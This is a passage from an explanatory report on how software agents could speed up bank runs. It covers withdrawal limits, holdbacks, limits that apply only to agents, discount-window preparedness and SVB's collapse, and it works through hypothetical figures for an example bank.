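In March 2020, institutions left funds that were close to the line. Households had the same figures and faced the same gates, but according to Cipriani and La Spada, they did not react to the line at all. Traffic to fund websites showed that investors gathered much more information about the institutional funds. An agent could check the figures every morning for a household with $3,000, so ordinary savers might start to run ahead of gates as company treasurers did.

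Households were inattentive, but they still withdrew 11 per cent of their money from prime funds. They were more likely to leave a fund if institutions were leaving another one run by the same company. An agent that read the fund's own accounts might have been less influenced by other investors' withdrawals.

To anticipate a gate, an agent must also predict what the bank will do. An agent with a fixed rule to withdraw at a severity of 60 will not withdraw at 55, even if the bank is likely to suspend payments at 58. A language model that reasons about other depositors might, since copies of R1 worked out what other investors in a fund would do. But a well-informed agent might also notice that no prime fund used its gate in March 2020 and conclude that the risk of a gate was small. None of the experiments with AI depositors described earlier included a gate, so they don't show which reasoning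 agents would follow.

Authorities could keep the trigger for a suspension secret or leave the decision to an official. Banks don't publish their liquid assets every day as the funds had to, so an agent would have less information. But it could still guess from the news that a suspension was close, and it might act on a poor guess.

### Brakes that do not depend on the bank's condition

When a restriction on withdrawals is always in force, depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw before it begins. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner found from wire-transfer records that a few large depositors drove the runs of 2023, so it makes sense to apply restrictions to large balances first.

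In April 2023 Liberty Street Economics described a way of holding back the last 5 per cent of an uninsured balance. A depositor with $1 million uninsured could withdraw $100,000 a day for nine days without restriction. On the tenth day she would get $50,000, and she would get the final $50,000 after a delay of, say, 45 days. If the bank failed in the meantime, part of that money would rank behind the deposits of people who had left their money in the bank.

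A 5 per cent holdback makes a large difference to the bank with 100 depositors. Without the rule, a depositor does better to leave once more than 28 others are leaving. Suppose the bank holds back 5 cents of every dollar withdrawn and pays it only after it has repaid the stayers in full. If 40 people leave, they take $38, and the bank has to raise $18 from its loans instead of $20. That leaves $57 for the 60 who stayed, or 95 cents each, the same as the leavers got. A depositor therefore does better to stay as long as fewer than 40 others leave.

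The rule would do less to slow withdrawals from a bank that looks certain to fail. A company with $10 million in uninsured deposits would risk up to $500,000 by withdrawing. But if it expected to lose 20 per cent, or $2 million, by staying, withdrawing would save it $1.5 million even if it lost the full $500,000.

A fee could remove the reason to run on a sound bank. If every depositor who withdrew after the first twenty got 70 cents, the price at which the bank can sell a dollar of loans, these withdrawals would cost the others nothing, and each depositor who stayed would still get $1.05. The drawback is that people who need their deposits to pay wages could suddenly find them worth only 70 cents on the dollar. And at an insolvent bank, agents would race to be among the twenty who escape the fee.

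American banks already set daily withdrawal limits for consumers, but these are too high to hold back a long run. If everyone withdrew as much as they could, the hypothetical bank with $50 billion of deposits would have to limit withdrawals to 5.6 per cent of each balance a day to stay below its tipping point of 28 per cent for five days. That is $560 for a household with $10,000 and $140,000 for a company with $2.5 million. The household could buy food and probably pay most bills, but the company could not pay $600,000 of wages on one day unless it had an exemption or started moving the money five days ahead.

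A delay on large transfers would affect fewer people. Suppose 1,000 companies each hold $10 million at that bank, and anything a company withdraws above $1 million a day has to wait until the next morning. In the first hour they could withdraw $1 billion instead of $10 billion. The other $9 billion of orders would be queued overnight, so the bank would know roughly how much cash to find by morning. Staff would have to keep the size of the queue confidential.

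The terms of American savings accounts must reserve the bank's right to demand at least seven days' notice of a withdrawal, but banks hardly ever use it. A bank that suddenly did so would signal that it was in trouble. Notice works better in an account that always requires it and pays more interest in return, because the customer has chosen to wait and the bank sends no signal by enforcing the terms.

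### What officials have considered since 2023

In a 2024 review of the options, Krogstrup and colleagues at Denmark's central bank listed more shareholders' capital, more liquid assets, wider deposit insurance, central-bank lending, and better arrangements for dealing with failed banks, but not limits on withdrawals. They also thought banks could use AI to watch withdrawal patterns and manage their cash. Each remedy has drawbacks. For example, if banks had to hold all their deposits in safe assets they could sell at once, runs would practically disappear, but someone else would have to finance loans to households and businesses.

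The closest their review comes to a way of slowing withdrawals is a cap on central bank digital currency, electronic money that people would hold directly with the central bank. Without a cap, depositors could flee from any bank into something completely safe. Evidence from money funds suggests that an easy refuge matters. Cipriani and La Spada found that prime funds lost more when the company that ran them also offered many funds holding only government debt. When such funds' share of a company's range was 10 percentage points higher, its prime funds lost an extra 6 percentage points of their assets over the 20-day run.

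But a cap limits only one way of moving money out of a bank. With a cap of $3,000 per household, the 2.5 million households at the hypothetical bank could still move $7.5 billion, or 15 per cent of its deposits, into digital currency. Companies could send their money to a very large bank, which is where much of it went in 2023. Krogstrup and colleagues thought that even unlimited digital currency might not make runs any quicker if technology makes withdrawals much faster anyway.

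*Swiss authorities, banks mull new rules to prevent bank runs* (Spezzati, Hirt and Martinuzzi, 2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Swiss officials and banks were discussing whether to spread more withdrawals over time, charge exit fees or pay more to customers who tied up their savings. One source feared that such rules could push clients to withdraw in advance. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter then called the report “totally wrong” and said that limits on withdrawals were not part of the government's review, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Chief Says Bank Withdrawal Curbs Aren’t on Table* (2023).

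Other official proposals would help a bank withstand fast withdrawals without slowing them. In January 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the American regulator of national banks, called for “better brakes”, meaning that midsize and large banks should hold enough liquidity to cover five days of severe outflows, according to Reg Report's *Reflecting on ‘lessons learned’ from ’23 bank failures, Hsu urges ‘better brakes’* (2024). British proposals would have banks test themselves against rapid outflows within a week, according to PYMNTS's *UK Debuts Rules to Protect Lenders Against Bank Runs*.

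The circuit breakers and kill switches in Breeden's June 2026 speech would apply to trading, not to deposits. For payments, she raised consent, liability and common technical standards. Stopping withdrawals is also a more severe step than halting trading in a share, because people use their deposits to pay bills such as rent.

The strongest support for an emergency stop comes from *Digital Bank Holidays*, in which the legal scholar Allen argued that deposit insurance cannot prevent every run. President Roosevelt briefly closed the banks in 1933, and she argued that governments should work out how to do the same in a digital economy. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024), she imagined a popular app telling all its users to move to a bank with a better rate. Fully insured customers could then drain a sound bank without being afraid. She thought a bank holiday, or milder restrictions on transactions,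 could give the authorities time to design a response to an unforeseen emergency.

A freeze would suit that case better than it would suit an ordinary panic, because losing a few days' extra interest does customers little harm. But they would also be unable to pay their bills, and customers of other banks might wonder whether their bank was next. EU authorities already have a narrower power to freeze payments at a failing bank, including deposit withdrawals, until the end of the next business day.

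### Limits aimed only at agents

A bank could set lower withdrawal limits for software agents than for customers acting themselves. Suppose the hypothetical bank let agents move $1,000 a day for each household and $100,000 for each company. If every customer had an agent and all the agents withdrew the maximum in the same hour, they could take out $3.5 billion, or 7 per cent of deposits, compared with $22.5 billion under the ordinary daily limits used earlier. Wages and bills would still go through if the limit exempted payrolls that the customer had already approved.

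JPMorgan's block on outside agents in retail accounts is such a limit, since it allows those agents no withdrawals. Barr's proposal that customers confirm each action would have a similar effect, because an agent could move money only as fast as its owner could answer.

To enforce a limit like this, the bank has to know which orders come from agents, which is already difficult when agents log in with customers' passwords. The limit would give providers a reason not to identify their agents, since identified agents would be slower. A bank could offset this by giving identified agents benefits such as reliable access and clear rules on who pays for mistakes. It would also have to watch for transfers that a customer's new bank requests on their behalf.

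A limit that applies only to agents would still let customers withdraw by hand. In an earlier example, a worrying story alarmed 40 depositors, but the bank survived because 15 of them never got round to withdrawing. An agent-only limit could restore that protection. But customers may be less likely to put off withdrawing if they get a message saying that the bank blocked their agent's attempt to move their money. If only ten of the 40 do nothing, the other 30 withdraw, and the bank passes its tipping point of 28.

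The limit would also treat customers unequally. A large company has treasury staff who can log in and send the payment themselves, while a household whose agent is blocked overnight may not find out until morning. Large uninsured balances matter most in a run, so the customers whose withdrawals most need slowing are also the best able to get around the limit. Even a limit that worked perfectly on software would leave a bank exposed to a run like SVB's, in which people made the withdrawals themselves.

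## Getting cash to banks fast enough

A bank that can pay every depositor who asks doesn't need to slow withdrawals. No bank keeps that much cash, but a central bank can create money and lend it against the bank's loans and securities. SVB, Signature and First Republic all sought such loans in March 2023, but regulators closed SVB and Signature before they could arrange enough.

### Four steps to a loan

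To borrow from the discount window, a bank signs legal agreements with its regional Reserve Bank, one of twelve in the Federal Reserve. It pledges collateral, meaning assets that the Reserve Bank can take if the bank doesn't repay. The Reserve Bank values those assets and deducts a safety margin, called a haircut. The bank can then ask for a loan of up to the remaining value, and the Reserve Bank credits the bank's account.

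A bank can borrow quickly from the Fed if it has signed up and pledged collateral beforehand, but pledging takes longer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve’s Discount Window*. Government securities held in the Fed's own transfer system can be moved in time for a same-day loan, but the Group of Thirty's *Bank Failures and Contagion* (2024) said the system needed upgrading before corporate bonds could be moved as quickly. The group, whose members are senior bankers, economists and former central bankers, also found that when banks pledge loans as collateral, supplying the data needed to value them can cause delays.

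A bank may also have already pledged its collateral to another lender. American banks borrow heavily from the Federal Home Loan Banks (FHLBanks), 11 government-sponsored lenders owned by their member banks. If a bank has pledged its mortgages to an FHLBank, the FHLBank has to release them or give up its prior claim before the Reserve Bank can lend against them.

The discount window also stops lending when Fedwire closes, generally at 7 p.m. Eastern (4 p.m. in California), according to the Federal Reserve's *General Information* page. FedNow and RTP never close, so a bank whose depositors withdraw their money on a Saturday must pay them mainly from cash it already has.

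### How SVB ran out of time

SVB's debt to the FHLBank of San Francisco had already risen from about $20 billion to $30 billion in the first eight days of March 2023, according to *Federal Home Loan Banks*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. On the afternoon of 9 March, SVB asked for another $20 billion and didn't get it. FHLBank officials blamed market conditions, the size and lateness of the request, and their need to understand what was happening at SVB. Unlike the Federal Reserve, which can create money, an FHLBank raises what it lends by selling debt during market hours.

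SVB had pledged more collateral to the FHLBank than its loans required. After SVB's successor repaid the $30 billion, the FHLBank released collateral with a market value of about $50 billion. On 9 March, FHLBank officials tried to help SVB free some of the surplus and pledge it to the San Francisco Fed, but SVB closed the next morning before they could move it. SVB borrowed as much as it could against the collateral already pledged at the discount window.

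That was not much, because the bank had prepared badly. The Federal Reserve Board's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* found that SVB had pledged little collateral there, had never made a test transaction, and could not quickly move securities from the bank that held them in custody. SVB also had not signed up for a separate Fed facility that lends cash against government securities.

Better preparation might not have saved SVB. The surplus of about $20 billion would have covered a fifth of the withdrawals SVB expected on 10 March. Over two days, customers had asked for or were about to ask for about $142 billion, while all of SVB's securities were worth about $102 billion at the end of 2022. The Reserve Bank would have had to lend within hours against almost everything SVB owned, including its loans to start-ups.

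Scott and Kortje (2025) argued in *Lender of Last Resort* that the Fed should have been able to do so because, in their view, SVB was still solvent. On the figures given earlier, its unrealised losses had left it only just solvent. The Federal Reserve Board was more cautious and thought the lack of preparation might explain how quickly SVB failed, but perhaps not why it failed.

Signature lost time because it could not move collateral outside operating hours. On Friday 10 March it missed the cut-off for sending securities from its custodian to the New York Fed. The FHLBank of New York worked around this by giving up its prior claim on $7.1 billion of Signature's securities. Signature asked for a second such agreement at the weekend, when the Fed's securities transfer system was shut, but regulators closed the bank before it had finished the list of collateral.

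First Republic had more time, and used that weekend to agree with both lenders on how to move its collateral between them. It later borrowed $109 billion from the discount window, according to Bank Director's *Who's Afraid of the Discount Window?* (2024), but still failed on 1 May.

### Rules written for a slower run

International rules require large banks to hold enough liquid assets, such as cash and government bonds, to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. This is the liquidity coverage ratio, and regulators calculate it by assuming that a fixed share of each kind of deposit leaves. The main American rates are:

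| Kind of deposit | Share assumed to leave in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Household, insured and stable | 3% |
| Other household | 10% |
| Company, uninsured, used for daily payments | 25% |
| Company, uninsured, other | 40% |
| Financial firm, not used for daily payments | 100% |

Washington Mutual's loss of 10 per cent of its deposits in 16 days would fall well within these assumptions, but SVB's losses would not. American regulators had exempted SVB from the rule. If it had applied, with the 40 per cent rate on all the bank's uninsured deposits, the assumed loss would have been about 38 per cent of deposits in 30 days. SVB's customers asked to withdraw 25 per cent in eight hours, and the bank expected requests for another 60 per cent the next day.

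SVB's own stress tests were also too mild. They assumed a large part of the outflow would come between days 31 and 90. In October 2022 the bank changed other assumptions, which lowered its estimate of the cash it needed for the first 30 days by about $13 billion. That change brought in no money, although the bank was also borrowing more from its FHLBank at the time.

In *Building Better Brakes for a Faster Financial World*, Michael Hsu (2024) pointed out that a bank can own plenty of liquid assets and still be unable to turn them into cash in time. It may get a poor price if it sells them in a hurry, and it may not find enough lenders willing to take them as collateral. In a run lasting minutes, a bank could rely only on cash in its account at the central bank and on loans against collateral that the central bank had already valued, because any step that required someone to review a file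 would take too long.

### A half-hour run on a $50 billion bank

The hypothetical bank with $50 billion of deposits has $10 billion in cash and, say, $40 billion in loans. Its corporate customers hold $22.5 billion of uninsured deposits. Suppose their agents withdraw all of it at an even pace over half an hour, or $750 million a minute, and the bank allows it. The Reserve Bank will lend 75 cents for each dollar of loans that the bank has pledged in advance, but cannot value any more loans that day.

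| Loans pledged in advance | Cash and borrowing available | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | After 13 minutes |
| $8 billion | $16 billion | After 21 minutes |
| $16.7 billion | $22.5 billion | It pays every uninsured deposit |

The liquidity coverage ratio would not protect this bank. It would require liquid assets equal to 3 per cent of the households' $25 billion plus 40 per cent of the companies' $25 billion, a total of $10.75 billion. Even if the bank held all of that in cash, it would run out after about 14 minutes.

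In the bottom row, the bank survives the run but owes the Reserve Bank $12.5 billion. If that loan costs 4 per cent a year and replaces deposits that cost 0.1 per cent, the bank pays an extra $488 million a year. At a profit of $1 for every $100 of deposits, as in the earlier example about interest rates, a bank this size makes $500 million a year. The loan would use up almost all of that unless the depositors came back or the bank borrowed more cheaply elsewhere.

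### Pledging loans before a run

Hsu's proposed five-day liquidity rule would count only a bank's cash at the central bank and the collateral it had already pledged to the discount window. He also suggested requiring banks to take out test loans. How strict the rule was would depend on the outflow it assumed, and Hsu did not give a figure. If regulators assumed that customers would withdraw half of their uninsured deposits, the hypothetical bank would need $11.25 billion, which would last 15 minutes at the pace above.

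The Group of Thirty went further, proposing that banks pledge enough collateral to cover all the money that could leave quickly, including all uninsured deposits and short-term borrowing (the bottom row of the table). Banks could pledge ordinary loans, so they would not have to stop lending in order to buy government bonds. The group considered this its most important reform and its cheapest.

The cost to banks depends on how much they have already pledged elsewhere. At the end of 2022, before any haircut, SVB was the only one of 37 banks in the $50 billion to $250 billion range without enough cash and collateral. After the researchers applied haircuts and deducted securities already pledged, about five of the 37 fell short, as did 30 of 931 smaller banks. Many more fell short when the researchers also deducted loans already pledged, often to FHLBanks. Those banks would have to borrow less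 elsewhere, attract more insured deposits or issue long-term debt.

Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, has proposed a stricter version that he calls the "pawnbroker for all seasons". Banks would have to cover insured deposits too, and the arrangement would replace both deposit insurance and the liquidity coverage ratio. The hypothetical bank could not comply, because it has $50 billion of deposits and its cash and the lending value of all its loans total only $40 billion. To comply without shedding deposits, it could raise $13.3 billion in shares or long-term debt, lend out the money and pledge the new loans too. The Group of Thirty, on whose working group King served, thought his plan would make the financial system safer but much smaller.

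The idea has supporters elsewhere. After Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss government commissioned *Regimes for Lender of Last Resort Assistance to Illiquid Monetary Institutions* from Paul Tucker, once King's deputy. In it, he also considered collateral that would cover all of a bank's short-term debts.

In 2024 Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thought banks should sign up for the discount window and test it, but did not necessarily need to place collateral there in advance, according to investingLive's *Bowman* (2024). She warned that forcing them to could have unintended consequences. If preparation is voluntary, though, each bank's managers decide whether to do it, and SVB's managers had not prepared.

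### What has changed since 2023

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, admitted in July 2023 that using the discount window could be "a little bit clunky". A Reuters analysis, published by Cyprus Mail as *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (2023), found that most banks with at least $100 billion in assets had tested the window often, while many small banks were unprepared.

The Fed has since made preparation easier. Since June 2026, banks have been able to upload lists of loans at any hour, according to the Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Direct* (2026) notice. Reserve Bank staff still have to analyse and approve each list, so a list uploaded at 2 a.m. on a Sunday will not produce cash immediately. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) also simplified its rules for banks that pledge loans but keep the documents. Most no longer need an inspection before they join that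 programme, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Both changes help a bank that pledges its loans months before a run much more than a bank that starts pledging them during one.

Extending the Fed's hours will take more time. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) decided to run Fedwire for 22 hours a day, six days a week, and said it was exploring whether to lend on more days too. If the extra day is Sunday, Fedwire still opens the evening before, and the discount window matches Fedwire's hours, the Fed could lend during the 2 a.m. run that Bill Foster imagined, but still not on a Saturday morning. The Board said it would offer a seventh day no sooner than two years after introducing the sixth.

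Congress is also working on this problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act* would require the Fed to review and improve the window's operations. A Senate bill would require an online platform for loans and keep the window open until 8 p.m., according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary* (2026). The extra hour would help a Californian bank on a weekday afternoon, but it wouldn't help banks on weekends.

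Bowman said in March 2026 that the Fed was considering more basic changes to the discount window, which she called "underutilized" (Roland, 2026, *US Fed mulls basic changes to bank discount window, Bowman says*). She complained that uncertainty about the window led banks to hoard liquid assets instead of lending. She wants banks to treat it as a credible and routine backstop, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform*.

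In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) proposed that holders of a new type of account, meant only for making payments, could not borrow from the discount window. If customers' agents all withdrew their money from such a firm at once, the firm would have to pay them from its own money.

The Group of Thirty thought the European Central Bank and the Bank of England had shown that central banks could lend promptly against many kinds of collateral, though doing so took a lot of work. British regulators' proposed tests of rapid outflows within a week resemble Hsu's five-day measure.

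### Foster's dashboards

The real-time dashboards that Foster wants would show the Fed which assets each bank could pledge. He told Banking Dive that large banks already have software that tracks their assets around the clock, but that small banks cannot get it even from the companies that run their back offices. He suggested that the government designate a free, open-source system that would handle a bank's accounts and regulatory reports and show which assets the bank could pledge. As of June 2026, he had not drafted a bill. He hoped that industry and open-source groups would produce a first version of the system within six months to a year, with AI coding agents doing the initial work.

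A live list of assets would save time only if the Fed could also value them and had the legal right to take them. At the hypothetical bank, a dashboard might show $40 billion of loans, but if the bank had pledged only $8 billion of them, it would still run out of money after 21 minutes. Foster also wants regulators to agree on definitions, so that every bank uses the same test for a troubled mortgage. Common definitions could speed up valuation and might matter more than a live display.

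### Insuring more of the money

Deposit insurance has an advantage over lending in a very fast run because it is already in force when the run starts. Nobody has to move collateral or open an office. Raising the American limit from $250,000 to $2.5 million would cover every company at the hypothetical bank.

It would have helped much less at SVB, whose ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion each, according to Scott and Kortje. Britain raised its limit from £85,000 to £120,000 in December 2025, which helps households and very small firms but not a company with a large payroll.

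Unlimited deposit insurance would protect even the largest depositors. The Group of Thirty objected that a few investors could then set up a bank, fill it with insured deposits and gamble with the money. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because others will bear the loss. Insuring only the accounts that companies use to pay wages and suppliers would cost less, but it would give companies a reason to relabel their savings as payment accounts. The group also discussed higher insurance limits for banks with safer businesses and more stable funding.

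### The limits of lending

A bank in trouble may refuse to borrow from the Fed because it fears depositors will find out. Hsu said many banks believed the discount window would not be a real option for them in a crisis. The Fed names borrowers only after about two years, but it publishes weekly totals for each regional Reserve Bank, and a sudden jump can point to one large borrower. An agent could read those totals as soon as they appeared and withdraw cash if it saw a jump. The totals would come too late to affect a run lasting minutes, but they could speed up one lasting weeks, like First Republic's.

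The Group of Thirty suggested that banks disclose how much collateral they have pledged. If an agent could see that a bank was able to pay every uninsured depositor at once, it would have much less reason to withdraw deposits because of a rumour. But it might also withdraw them sooner if the bank's disclosed collateral started to fall.

Krogstrup and colleagues warned that wider emergency lending could also encourage banks to take risks, expose the central bank to losses and disrupt lending between banks. The Group of Thirty accepted that easier loans could encourage risk-taking, but argued that its own plan would make banks with risky funding pledge more collateral. It also argued that central banks discount the value of collateral enough to avoid losses.

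A haircut protects the central bank but not the depositors who withdraw last. The insolvent version of the bank with 100 depositors has $20 in cash and $80 of loans that will repay only $72. If a regulator closes it before anyone leaves and waits for the loans to mature, each depositor gets 92 cents. If the central bank instead lends $60 against the loans during a run, the 80 depositors with the fastest agents get their full dollar. The central bank then takes its $60 out of the $72, and the last 20 depositors share the remaining $12, or 60 cents each. They bear the whole $8 loss, or the deposit insurer does if they are insured.

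To prevent that, the central bank would have to judge within minutes whether a bank was solvent. Scott and Kortje argued in 2025 that SVB had been solvent, but the Group of Thirty wrote in 2024 that all three failed American banks had underlying solvency problems.
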